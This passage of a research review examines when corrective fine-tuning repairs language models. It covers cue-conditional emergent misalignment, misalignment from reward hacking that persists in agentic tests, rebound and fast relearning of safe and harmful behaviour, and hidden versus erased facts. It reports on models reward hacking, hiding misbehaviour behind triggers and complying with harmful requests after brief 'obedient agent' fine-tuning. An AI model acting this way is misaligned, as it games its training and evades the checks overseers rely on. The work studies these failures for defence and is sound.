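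Training on insecure code raises both *a* and *b*. Benign conversations contain no cue, so training on them afterwards lowers *a* but doesn't change *b*. Misaligned answers become less likely with or without the cue, but the gap in log-odds between the two cases stays the same. When insecure code and benign conversations are mixed, both affect the weights throughout the run. The model can fit both by lowering *a* and raising *b*, so training favors distinguishing the two contexts.

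The measured rates for GPT-4o roughly match this description. The last column gives the gap in log-odds between the two kinds of prompt, which is the estimate of *b*.

| Training | Without a cue | With a cue | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | 0.04–0.1% | 0.41% | 1.4–2.3 |
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% | over 4.2 |

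Later repair left the gap about the same, while the gap with mixing was more than twice as large. These figures are only suggestive evidence for the explanation. Those for insecure code alone come from Betley and colleagues' original study, which may have used a different code cue, and the repaired model gave very few misaligned answers. A real model also has far more than two ways to represent a context. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it accounts for why mixing and later repair look equally good on ordinary questions and so different under the cue.

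The toy model also suggests training on good examples that contain the cue. These have *c* equal to 1, so they lower *a* + *b* directly. A developer who knows that insecure code caused the problem could train on secure code, or on harmless questions with good answers in a code format. General conversations would need to lower *a* much further to get the same result. The repair experiment used general data, so it doesn't show how well targeted data would work.

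### Chat training after reward hacking

Conditional misalignment matters more when one of the model's main uses triggers it. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes such a case. During reinforcement learning, the models had learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. This made them broadly misaligned.

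The developers then gave these models safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary conversations. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared in conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, where a model carries out a task over many steps. The tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The case fits the two-component account, because the safety training covered conversations and the reward hacking had happened outside them. It also suggests that the 0.41% in the GPT-4o experiment isn't a general estimate of how much misbehavior remains after later corrective training. That experiment used simple questions in an unusual format, whereas an agentic task resembles the original training much more closely and gives the model many more opportunities to misbehave.

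Because the safety training came after the reinforcement learning, the result doesn't show whether the same conversations would have worked better during it. MacDiarmid and colleagues did reduce emergent misalignment by 75–90% during reinforcement learning by telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable, a form of inoculation prompting. But this changes what the cheating implies about the model's character, whereas safety training gives the model examples of good behaviour, so comparing the two figures wouldn't isolate the effect of timing.

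A proper test would compare two runs with the same safety conversations and the same number of updates, one alternating the conversations with the reinforcement learning and the other saving them for the end. The toy model gives some reason to doubt that moving the conversations earlier would be enough. If they still contained no agentic tasks, the model could learn to behave well in conversations and keep cheating elsewhere. Adding agentic examples of good behaviour might matter more than the timing.

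### The missing control with unrelated text

A successful repair doesn't show that the model learned anything from the benign content, because any further training might erase recent harmful training, just as harmful training erases earlier good behaviour.

A reader raised this objection to a small study in *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations*, by Tennant, Timm and colleagues. The study first trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 2,752 examples of dangerous medical advice. The model became misaligned on the standard questions and got many more facts wrong. In one answer, it named Mickey Mouse as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*.

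One experiment tested whether optimistic writing about AI could make a misaligned model behave better. A language model turned several optimistic essays into questions and answers about the future of AI, and the misaligned model was then trained on them for four epochs. Misalignment returned to roughly its original level. The number of factual errors did too, even though the essays were unlikely to teach the model facts about unrelated subjects such as Shakespeare.

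That second recovery makes it more plausible that the optimistic answers worked simply by weakening the model's habit of giving absurd answers, though they may instead have worked by teaching it that AI is good. The repair used the same learning rate as the harmful training and four times as many passes over its data, so it could have overwritten a good deal. The study had no comparison run on text unrelated to AI.

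Such a control would start several runs from the same misaligned model, with the same number of tokens, updates and learning rate:

- Optimistic answers about AI, as in the original study.
- Answers of similar length and style on a neutral subject, such as gardening.
- Ordinary text that isn't a conversation and has no assistant in it.

If training on gardening answers worked as well as training on optimistic answers about AI, the benefit would not depend on the subject of AI. The gardening answers might still help by showing an assistant that answers sensibly, so the control also needs text without an assistant. If that text worked equally well, the best explanation would be that the model was forgetting the harmful fine-tuning.

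The health advice in Wang and colleagues' experiment is a partial control, because it has nothing to do with code or the character of AI systems. It worked almost as well as secure code on the standard questions. But correct health advice still shows an assistant being careful, so the result doesn't establish whether the model improved by learning from good behaviour or by forgetting the harmful training.

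If the repair works mainly by overwriting the earlier fine-tuning, the same text could do much less when mixed into the harmful run, because new bad examples would keep restoring the behaviour. Overwriting could also erase useful skills the model learned in fine-tuning, so the developer would need to test those as well as safety. If the repair depends mainly on the content of the examples, there is less reason to expect them to work better after the harmful run than during it.

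## How quickly lost alignment returns and is lost again

One way to test whether benign training erases the effects of harmful fine-tuning is to repeat the fine-tuning on the same harmful data and see whether it works faster the second time. Psychologists have applied this kind of test to human memory since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much less practice he needed to relearn them. If a list takes 20 repetitions to learn and 12 to relearn, the savings are 40%, even if the person could recall none of it before relearning. Hetherington and Seidenberg found large savings in small neural networks. Recent experiments suggest that language models also relearn both good and bad behaviour faster than they first learned it.

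### Training a behaviour in, out and in again

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models in three stages:

1. **Forward.** The model trains on examples of one behaviour, such as safe answers to harmful requests.
2. **Reverse.** It trains on examples of the opposite behaviour.
3. **Re-exposure.** It trains on the first kind of data again.

They did this in four settings, with 8,192 examples per stage.

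| Setting | Stages 1 and 3 | Stage 2 | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe answers to BeaverTails prompts | Unsafe answers | Rate of safe answers |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful or incorrect advice | Correct advice | Rate of misaligned answers |
| Film reviews | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Positivity of the text |
| Film reviews, reversed | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | Positivity of the text |

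The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and the base version of Qwen3-8B, but left Qwen out of the safety tests. Another model wrote the safe answers because the models had learned poorly from the human-written ones in BeaverTails. Relearning may therefore look easier in this experiment than it would be with less consistent data.

Huang and colleagues varied the length of Stage 1 and measured how quickly the behaviour returned in Stage 3. They saved copies of each model throughout Stage 2 and began Stage 3 from the copy whose score was closest to that of the original pretrained model. Without this step, a model that still gave 30% safe answers after Stage 2 would probably reach 90% sooner than one that gave 20%, just because it started closer. Any remaining difference in speed has to come from something the score doesn't capture.

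### What a longer first stage changed

In Stage 2, the models quickly returned to about their original scores, no matter how long Stage 1 had lasted. This return, called rebound, happened with bad behaviour as well as good. A few steps of training on correct advice removed most of the emergent misalignment.

In Stage 3, models with a longer Stage 1 relearned the behaviour faster. Huang and colleagues call this the rehearsal priming effect. The pattern held in all four settings, with results averaged over three runs.

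They show the speeds only as curves, but they give figures for what the models retained before Stage 3 began. For Gemma 2 2B, they measured the average log probability per token of the Stage 1 data. A number closer to zero means the model assigns the text a higher probability. The table shows averages over their three runs.

| Steps in Stage 1 | Safe answers | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Harmful advice |
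|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | −1.380 | −2.990 | −3.037 | −2.326 |
| 128 | −1.148 | −2.882 | −2.919 | −2.164 |
| 256 | −1.106 | −2.875 | −2.914 | −2.188 |
| 512 | −1.072 | −2.869 | −2.909 | −2.100 |
| 1,024 | −1.044 | −2.863 | −2.902 | −2.143 |

A model went through 1,024 steps of safety training, then a reverse stage that cancelled the training's effect on its score. Its typical probability for each token of the safe answers was still 35%, compared with 25% in the original model. The two models would have looked about equally safe in a test of behaviour alone.

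Most of the increase appears between 0 and 128 steps, but some of it may come from Stage 2. Negative film reviews resemble positive ones in vocabulary and format, so training on either probably makes both more likely. The original model had trained on neither. Comparing the models with 128 to 1,024 steps is fairer because they all went through a reverse stage. Over that range, the typical token probability rose by about 11% for safe answers but only about 2% for film reviews. The trend for harmful advice is noisy, and in one run the model with 1,024 steps retained less than the model with 128.

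### The theory in its simplest form

Huang and colleagues derived a formula for how one training step changes a model's behaviour. In the simplest case, the model answers a prompt with a single token, and every token counts as either aligned or non-aligned. "Aligned" means showing whatever behaviour the score measures, so in the emergent misalignment setting the harmful answers count as aligned.

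Let $\pi_+$ be the probability of an aligned answer and $\pi_- = 1 - \pi_+$ the probability of a non-aligned one. Let $p_i^+$ be the probability of token *i* given that the answer is aligned, $p_i^-$ its probability given that the answer is non-aligned, and $d_i$ its share of the training data. For a small learning rate η,

$$\Delta\pi_+ \approx \eta\,\pi_+\pi_-\left[\sum_i d_i\,(p_i^+ - p_i^-) \;-\; \pi_+\sum_i (p_i^+)^2 \;+\; \pi_-\sum_i (p_i^-)^2\right]$$

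The factor $\pi_+\pi_-$ limits the speed of any change. It is largest when the two kinds of answer are equally likely and close to zero when the model almost always gives one kind. The first sum, the driving term, is positive when the data match the model's aligned answers better than its non-aligned ones.

The other two sums make up the rebound term. A training step raises the scores of tokens that appear in the data, but it also lowers every token's score in proportion to its current probability. This reduction is largest for the tokens the model favours most.

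Suppose $\pi_+$ is 0.9. If the model puts all its aligned probability on one token, such as a stock refusal, the first part of the rebound term is −0.9 × 1² = −0.9. If it spreads that probability evenly over four tokens, the first part is −0.9 × (4 × 0.25²) = −0.225. Suppose also that the non-aligned probability is spread evenly over ten tokens, which adds 0.01 in both cases, and that the new data match both kinds of answer equally well, so the driving term is zero. The model with one stock refusal then loses its alignment about four times as fast.

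The formula also implies that moving a model back is easier than moving it further. If the data exactly match the model's aligned answers, the bracket simplifies to

$$\pi_-\left(\sum_i (p_i^+)^2 + \sum_i (p_i^-)^2\right)$$

If the training data exactly match the model's non-aligned answers, the bracket has the opposite sign and $\pi_+$ replaces $\pi_-$. At $\pi_+ = 0.9$, harmful data therefore lower the score nine times as fast as good data raise it. At $\pi_+ = 0.1$, good data have the ninefold advantage, which fits the quick recovery of the misaligned models.

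Faster relearning comes from the driving term. Stage 2 can return $\pi_+$ to its original value without restoring how the model divides probability among the aligned answers. Suppose the original model gives an aligned answer 20% of the time, divided equally among four tokens, and Stage 1 teaches it to use one of them. After Stage 2 the total is 20% again, but that token now makes up 70% of it and the others 10% each. When the model trains on that token again, the driving term is 0.7, compared with 0.25 the first time. With four equally likely non-aligned tokens, the whole bracket is 0.80 instead of 0.40, so the score starts to rise twice as fast.

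### Assumptions and a test with stock refusals

The simple formula assumes a training step changes each token's score separately. In a real model, training on one token in one context also changes the scores of other tokens in other contexts. The full version describes these effects with a matrix called the neural tangent kernel, and assumes this matrix stays fixed within each step. Huang and colleagues, who took this approach from Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025), warn that the kernel may not be stable enough in the largest models. Their main result covers only supervised fine-tuning, and they don't expect the description to hold for pretraining.

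To test the rebound term, they trained Llama and Gemma on four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts. The first repeated a single refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The second used ten such refusals, the third used ordinary safe answers written by another model, and the fourth used those answers rewritten in ten styles, from witty to technical.

Models trained on more varied answers became safer in Stage 1. In Stage 2, models trained on narrower answers became unsafe faster, even when the researchers compared them at equal safety scores. The same happened when Stage 2 used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset not specifically about safety.

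This agrees with the theory, but the experiments test only the direction of its predictions. The researchers didn't measure the driving and rebound terms in their models, so another theory that predicts the same directions would fit just as well. For example, a model trained on one sentence may have learned less about which requests are harmful. Either explanation would be a reason not to build a repair set from a few stock refusals.

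### An earlier account based on the amount of data

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of rebound in *Language Models Resist Alignment* and attribute it to the size of the pretraining data. They treat a language model as a program that compresses all its training data, since text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. A model with limited capacity does best overall by favouring the larger dataset. When further fine-tuning disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If there is a thousand times more pretraining text than alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

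Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. They call the tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance, which makes a pretrained model hard to align, and rebound, which returns an aligned model to its earlier behaviour.

In one test for resistance, researchers saved copies of a model at three points in fine-tuning and trained each copy on text that another had written. Training an earlier copy on a later copy's text gave a higher loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1721 against 0.1719, and the largest was 0.3229 against 0.2268. The losses are also hard to compare because they come from different texts, and the earlier copies may simply have written more predictable answers.

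In the rebound experiments, which are more relevant to repair, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started the second stage with better scores, but those scores fell faster at first and then more slowly. In further tests, the initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

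This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that rebound was rapid however long Stage 1 lasted. But Ji and colleagues compared models with different starting scores, and a model that starts higher has further to fall. They also varied the number of examples, whereas Huang and colleagues varied the number of training steps. Both groups found that extra training in a behaviour did little to protect it from data that taught the opposite.

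The two accounts differ more on what remains after the score returns to normal. Elasticity, the pull towards pretraining, explains why safety training is easy to undo. It doesn't alone explain why a model with a longer Stage 1 still assigns higher probability to the Stage 1 data, or relearns the behaviour faster. Huang and colleagues consider their results compatible with elasticity but think it needs an addition to explain these effects.

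Elasticity also doesn't show when to correct a model, because its main theorem treats the datasets as one combined collection. Under that theorem, the order of the datasets has no effect, and only the amount of corrective data would matter. But models relearn faster after a longer Stage 1, which shows that their training history matters too.

### Fast repair and fast relapse

The three stages correspond to two situations a developer might face. In the first, a model learns to behave safely, fine-tuning damages that behaviour, and the developer repairs it in Stage 3. The repair should be fast because traces of the earlier safety training remain, and faster if that training was long. This may be why a few examples were enough to restore safe behaviour in some models in earlier experiments.

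The experiment reused the kind of data from which the model had first learned the behaviour. A developer may not have such data for someone else's model, but related data may be enough. Huang and colleagues cite work on unlearning, in which developers train a model to stop revealing certain knowledge, and small amounts of loosely related, harmless text brought the knowledge back. They suggest that the same mechanism could explain the experiment's result, but they didn't test this.

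In the second situation, a model first learns harmful behaviour from bad data (Stage 1), the developer then repairs it by training on good examples (Stage 2), and the model may later be trained on similar bad data (Stage 3). Huang and colleagues found that after a repair, a few steps of harmful fine-tuning brought back the full emergent misalignment. Longer harmful training in Stage 1 made this relapse faster, so a developer who discovers the problem late may have a model that relapses more easily, even if its score after the repair is just as good.

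This matters most for models that other people will fine-tune, such as those with downloadable weights. Harmless data is also a risk, since further training on Alpaca made the safety-trained models less safe. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on Ji and colleagues' theory, argues that the examples most likely to make an aligned model revert are those that produce large gradients because they differ sharply from what the model would write. A developer might therefore screen later training data for such examples as well as for harmful content.

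None of these experiments shows whether correction during training would last longer, because Huang and colleagues always trained on the opposing data in separate stages. Mixing the data could leave weaker traces of the harmful behaviour, since the good examples would counteract it from the beginning. But the model would still train on every harmful example, and the experiments with code cues suggest that mixing can hide misbehaviour without removing it.

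Researchers could test which timing gives the more durable repair by training two models on the same examples, one with the corrective examples mixed into fine-tuning and one with them added afterward. They would choose copies of the two models with equal misalignment scores, both with and without cues, and train each copy on the same small set of new harmful examples. The more durable repair would be the one that took more training steps to undo. Before releasing any repaired model, a developer can train a copy of it on harmful examples in the same way and count the steps until misalignment returns.

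## Facts that are hidden and facts that are erased

Fast relearning is indirect evidence that a model has kept some trace of a behaviour it no longer shows. With facts, a developer can test this more directly by retraining the model on some of the facts it seems to have forgotten, then asking about others that weren't in the retraining data. If the model answers those correctly, it must have stored them all along.

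Researchers call it spurious forgetting when a model loses access to facts it still stores. Retraining can bring these facts back without teaching them again, and sometimes a different prompt is enough. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues restored performance on earlier tasks by giving the model part of a correct explanation, or even by adding a meaningless suffix to the instructions.

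### A recovery test with invented people

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented people so that they knew exactly which facts the model had met. They trained a new model in three stages:

1. It read biographies of 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer.
2. It learned to answer questions about people from that group. The biographies had already supplied the facts, so this stage mainly taught the model to use them in answers.
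3. It trained on questions and answers about 20,000 new people.

Within 150 steps of the third stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, and it later rose to about 20%.

To find out what the model still stored, the researchers saved copies of it throughout training. They trained each copy for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The two halves shared no facts, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of the third stage, after 62,500 steps, scored 96%.

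Almost all of the facts that seemed lost were therefore still stored but inaccessible. If anything, the measured difference is too small, because the recovered scores required the whole answer to be right, while the 10% counted only its first token. The 4% still missing at the end may be facts that training had erased, or facts that one epoch of retraining was too little to recover.

An unstable start to training didn't cause the collapse. Lower learning rates only delayed it, from about 200 steps at a rate of 0.000005 to about 1,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. The size of the new task mattered more, and there was little forgetting when each new task covered only 20 people.

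Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that presented it as an "absolutely obedient agent". After ten passes over these examples, the model complied with 99.8% of harmful requests, up from 0%. Training it on ten refusals written by the original model, also for ten passes, lowered the rate to 0.77%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies provide, because a model that had started refusing everything would get the same score.

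### The explanation in the weights

Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of "task alignment", their term for a model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. To locate this loss, they measured the angles between the weight changes from different stages of training. An angle near zero means that two changes were in nearly the same directions, and an angle near 90° means that the directions were almost entirely different.

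The first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier training on questions had. The loss on the old questions rose steeply over those steps, so the researchers conclude that the steps undid the earlier training. Later steps used very different directions, especially in the bottom layers, which process the input first.

A short calculation shows why changes in new directions can leave old information intact. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs *X* by weights *W*, and training adds a change Δ*W* that satisfies $W^\top \Delta W = 0$. The overlap between the old outputs and the change in them is then

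$$(WX)^\top(\Delta W X) = X^\top W^\top \Delta W X = 0$$

The weight change Δ*W* shifts the outputs at right angles to the original outputs, so it adds to them without overwriting what was there. Later layers may still process the result incorrectly. The proof covers stacked linear layers, which are much simpler than a language model, and the condition on Δ*W* holds only approximately, and only in the bottom layers.

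Zheng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the total shift in the network's output. This limit grows with the number of layers that change, so they freeze the bottom layers during the third stage. The table compares this remedy with others.

| Method during training on the new people | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of examples the model generated | 18.9% | 99.9% |
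| Subtracting part of the weight change afterwards | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old examples | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old examples | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing did better than the other methods that use no old data, but much worse than replaying old data. Self-generated replay did poorly here, although it worked in Marek and colleagues' experiments. Fewer than a fifth of the generated examples were usable and matched real ones, and many contained invented facts. A model's own text may be a good substitute for general language but a poor one for exact facts about thousands of individuals.

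The best number of layers to freeze depends on the task. Freezing the bottom six layers of Llama 2 during the "obedient agent" training kept the rate of harmful compliance at 1.15%. When a model had to learn edited facts in ten successive tasks, freezing one layer after the first task raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51%.

The 96% from the recovery test and the 81% from replay aren't a fair comparison of timing, even though both used half of the old examples. The recovery run trained only on old questions and was tested only on them, so the repaired model may have forgotten some of the new people. The model with replay still answered 99.9% of the new questions.

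### Facts that return without replay

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the old facts came back only when the model trained on similar questions. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which old facts return while the model trains only on new ones.

They also used invented people with six attributes. They divided the possible answers for each attribute, such as the list of cities, into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from one half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers from the other. A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learned both groups together, then trained on 500 new people.

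If the new people's answers came from both halves, the model slowly forgot groups A and B. If they came only from group B's half, recall of group B barely changed at first, but recall of group A went through three phases. In a transformer with the standard types of layer, it fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93%, and then declined to 75% by about step 1,000. No fact about group A appeared in this training, so the recovery must have come from facts the model still stored.

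A simpler transformer, without the usual feed-forward layers, fell further, to 12%. For 86% of the facts about group A, it still ranked the right answer first among the answers in their own half. Most of its errors came from ranking the new people's cities above the old ones, not from confusing one old city with another.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a rapid collapse of this kind and described much of the old knowledge as "erased". The newer results show that a sudden drop in accuracy doesn't prove that knowledge has been erased.

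### Three ingredients of the collapse

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a small network that stores each fact as a link between a key (who or what the question is about) and a value (the answer). The key of fact *i* is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where μ is the same for every fact, $e_i$ is a random direction specific to that fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, and multiplies it by a second matrix to get a score for each answer.

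The three phases appeared only when the network had all of these features:

- **Keys with shared structure.** Questions about where people live all look alike, apart from the name. With less in common between the keys, the collapse gave way to gradual forgetting.
- **New answers concentrated in one region.** When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the network again forgot only gradually.
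- **Normalisation.** This is the rescaling to a fixed length, which transformers also use. Without it, the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

The shared part of the keys explains why facts that the model isn't training on move at all. In the two-weight example, training on one input changed the answer to any input that overlapped with it. The same happens to the hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact during training on *n* new facts:

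$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b \cdot k_a)\,\delta_b \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

The dot means the rate of change over training, $\delta_b$ is the gradient of new fact *b*'s loss with respect to its hidden state, and $\bar\delta$ is the average of these gradients. Any two keys overlap by about α, so every old fact moves in nearly the same direction. If all the new answers lie in one region, the gradients all push towards it, and they push the old facts that way too.

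The common push also acts much faster than the network learns individual facts. It enters each hidden state with weight α, while a new fact's own error enters its hidden state with weight 1/*n*. With this network's α = 0.5 and *n* = 128 new facts, the first weight is 64 times the second. The old facts therefore collapse before the network has learned many new ones.

### Why the shift grows and then shrinks

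Let *s* be the distance that the average hidden state of the old facts has moved. Palit and colleagues derive an approximate equation for it:

$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here *d* is the number of dimensions in a hidden state, and σ is the size of the part specific to each new fact. The two γ terms are margins, averaged over the new facts. The shared margin $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how far the common direction favours the correct answer over the network's current prediction. The individual margin $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the fact-specific part.

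Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the sign of the bracketed term determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. At the start, *s* is zero and only the shared margin contributes. This margin is positive because moving towards the new region improves the predictions, so the shift begins. Once the predictions are in the right region, the common direction doesn't distinguish between the answers there, and the shared margin drops to nearly zero.

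The shift keeps growing because the network still assigns high probability to wrong answers for most of the new people, which makes the individual margin negative. Normalisation fixes the total length of the hidden state, so the fact-specific part shrinks as the common part grows. While the fact-specific part favours wrong answers, shrinking it lowers the loss. This also shrinks the fact-specific parts for the old facts, even though those favoured the right answers.

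Once the network has learned the new facts, the part specific to each fact points to the correct answer, and the individual margin turns positive. A large common part now interferes, so training reduces it, and the old facts become readable again.

Some made-up values show the change of sign. Let σ = 1, *s* = 0.5 and $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ = 0.1. With an individual margin of −1, the brackets contain 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the shift grows. With a margin of +1, they contain 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the shift shrinks towards 0.1, where the two terms cancel.

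Without normalisation, the equation reduces to $\dot s = \alpha\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$. This has no term that could reverse the shift, so the collapse is permanent.

A more exact version of the equation reproduced the shift in the small network to within 1% of its range. That calculation used margins measured during the same run, so it confirms the link between the margins and the shift but doesn't predict the margins.

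Recovery is incomplete for two reasons. The force that reverses the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift can remain. Each old fact also moves slightly in its own direction, because its key overlaps more with some new keys than with others. No term in the equations reverses these individual movements, so they add up as long as the network makes errors on the new facts. When the network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

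### Removing the shift

If the common shift hides the old facts, removing it should reveal them. In the transformer with standard layers, Palit and colleagues measured how much each answer's score had changed since the start of fine-tuning. They averaged the changes over all old facts about the same attribute and subtracted the average. This raised accuracy on group A from 53% to 99% at the worst point of the collapse. In the simpler transformer, subtraction also removed the collapse and left only a slow decline. The method can diagnose the loss but isn't a practical repair, because it requires the model's original scores on known old facts.

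A pretrained model has no single set of similar questions to average over, so for the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the researchers edited the weights instead. They took the change in each weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning and removed its top singular direction, the pattern that accounts for the largest part of the change. That direction should contain most of what the new facts have in common.

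The old facts were 422 that the model already knew, on subjects such as companies' headquarters. It recalled them with 87% accuracy before fine-tuning. In separate runs, the model learned either randomly chosen employers and cities for invented people or the manufacturers of real products. The edit was temporary, and training always continued from the unedited weights.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
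|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect on recall of the old facts. The edit lowered accuracy on the new facts, but when edited and unedited models had equal accuracy on new facts about products, the edited ones recalled more old facts. With about a third of the new facts learned, for example, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%. This suggests that the edit didn't simply return the model to an earlier point in training.

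Recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered during ordinary training when the facts were about invented people, but it never recovered when they were about real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model is to its carmaker. On their account, the common direction keeps helping the model choose between answers, so training does not remove it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

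The common shift may not explain every collapse. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the new people's answers came from the same lists as the old answers. When Palit and colleagues drew new answers from the whole range, their models forgot only gradually. So the two collapses may have different causes, even though most of the facts survived in both.

### What this implies for the timing of correction

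A repair soon after a collapse can look more powerful than it is. Zheng and colleagues tested this directly and found that their brief retraining mostly restored access to facts that were still there. This could also help explain the rapid re-alignment in earlier experiments, but that is an inference, because those studies examined behaviour and didn't test for stored facts in this way.

Some of the recovery may need no corrective data at all. Palit and colleagues observed such recovery in their small networks and, with invented people, in OLMo 2. A developer can't count on it, because old facts didn't return when OLMo 2 learned about real products, and hardly returned in Zheng and colleagues' model. But it suggests a control that repair experiments usually lack, a copy of the damaged model that is trained further on the new task for as many steps as the repair takes. If the copy's old abilities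 also improve, the corrective data didn't cause all of the recovery.

In Palit and colleagues' transformers, the point of worst forgetting depended on how much of the new task the model had learned. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved that point from step 34 to step 100 in the simpler transformer, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. A higher learning rate also made the forgetting more severe. Two studies that measure forgetting after the same number of steps could therefore test one model when its forgetting is worst and another after it has recovered.

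Longer training on the new task causes more lasting damage. In the small key-and-value network, removing the shared part of the weight change restored every old fact at the worst point of the collapse, but only 91% after about 1,000 steps. In OLMo 2, between steps 80 and 400, the edited model's recall fell from 77% to 70% with invented people and from 88% to 79% with products. The loss was slower in Zheng and colleagues' model, where retraining still recovered 96% after 62,500 steps at a low learning rate.

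Preventing the collapse doesn't necessarily protect the facts. When Palit and colleagues blocked the common shift at every step in the small network, the collapse disappeared, but the individual movements continued as before. After 5,000 steps, the network recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the block.

Replaying a few old facts had a similar limitation. The researchers replayed 16 of the 128 old facts during training and tested the rest. Replay raised accuracy at the worst point from 17% to 50%, but final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. It counteracted the shift common to all old facts but did little about the damage specific to each fact that wasn't replayed.

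Image classifiers seem to behave in the opposite way. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, tested whether a new output layer could still separate the old classes using the network's internal features. Replaying a few old images preserved those features, but keeping the network's own answers accurate required replaying far more. The difference may arise because a picture of one cat helps to preserve what all cats have in common, whereas one person's birthplace can't be inferred from another's.

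Lanzillotta and colleagues also give a reason long training without replay can erase old information in classifiers. In their theory, once training has settled, weight decay multiplies what remains of an old class's average features by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. In their experiments, though, pretrained networks lost almost none of this information even with very little replay.

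None of these studies compares replay during training with a later repair that uses the same old facts and keeps the new task in the data. Their results suggest that the choice between them matters less for facts that are only hidden, since either method can restore access to them. An erased fact can return only if the corrective data contain it or something that implies it. For those facts, correcting earlier or stopping the new training sooner should help more.

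A developer can estimate how many old facts are hidden and how many are erased by leaving some of them out of the corrective data. Any improvement on those facts after the repair comes from restored access. The remaining shortfall is an upper limit on how many of them were erased, because a longer repair might recover some.

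## Damage to output embeddings, prevented or edited afterwards

When a developer fine-tunes a mostly English model on Korean text, the model becomes less likely to produce the many English words that never appear in the new data. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trace much of the resulting forgetting to the network's last layer. They compare preventing this damage during training with editing the weights afterwards.

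### Why absent tokens drift

The last layer holds an output embedding for every token in the vocabulary. This is a list of weights $w_t$ that turns *h*, the network's internal state after reading the text so far, into a score for token *t*. The score is $h \cdot w_t$, and a function called softmax converts all the scores into probabilities $p_t$. The gradient of the next-token loss for each output embedding is

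$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = y])\,h$$

where *y* is the token that really came next and the bracket is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. A training step moves the correct token's embedding towards *h* and every other embedding away from it, which lowers the other tokens' scores. A token that never comes next in the new data therefore gets only downward pushes. Each push is tiny, because the model already gives English words a very low probability in Korean text, but the pushes all point in similar directions and add up.

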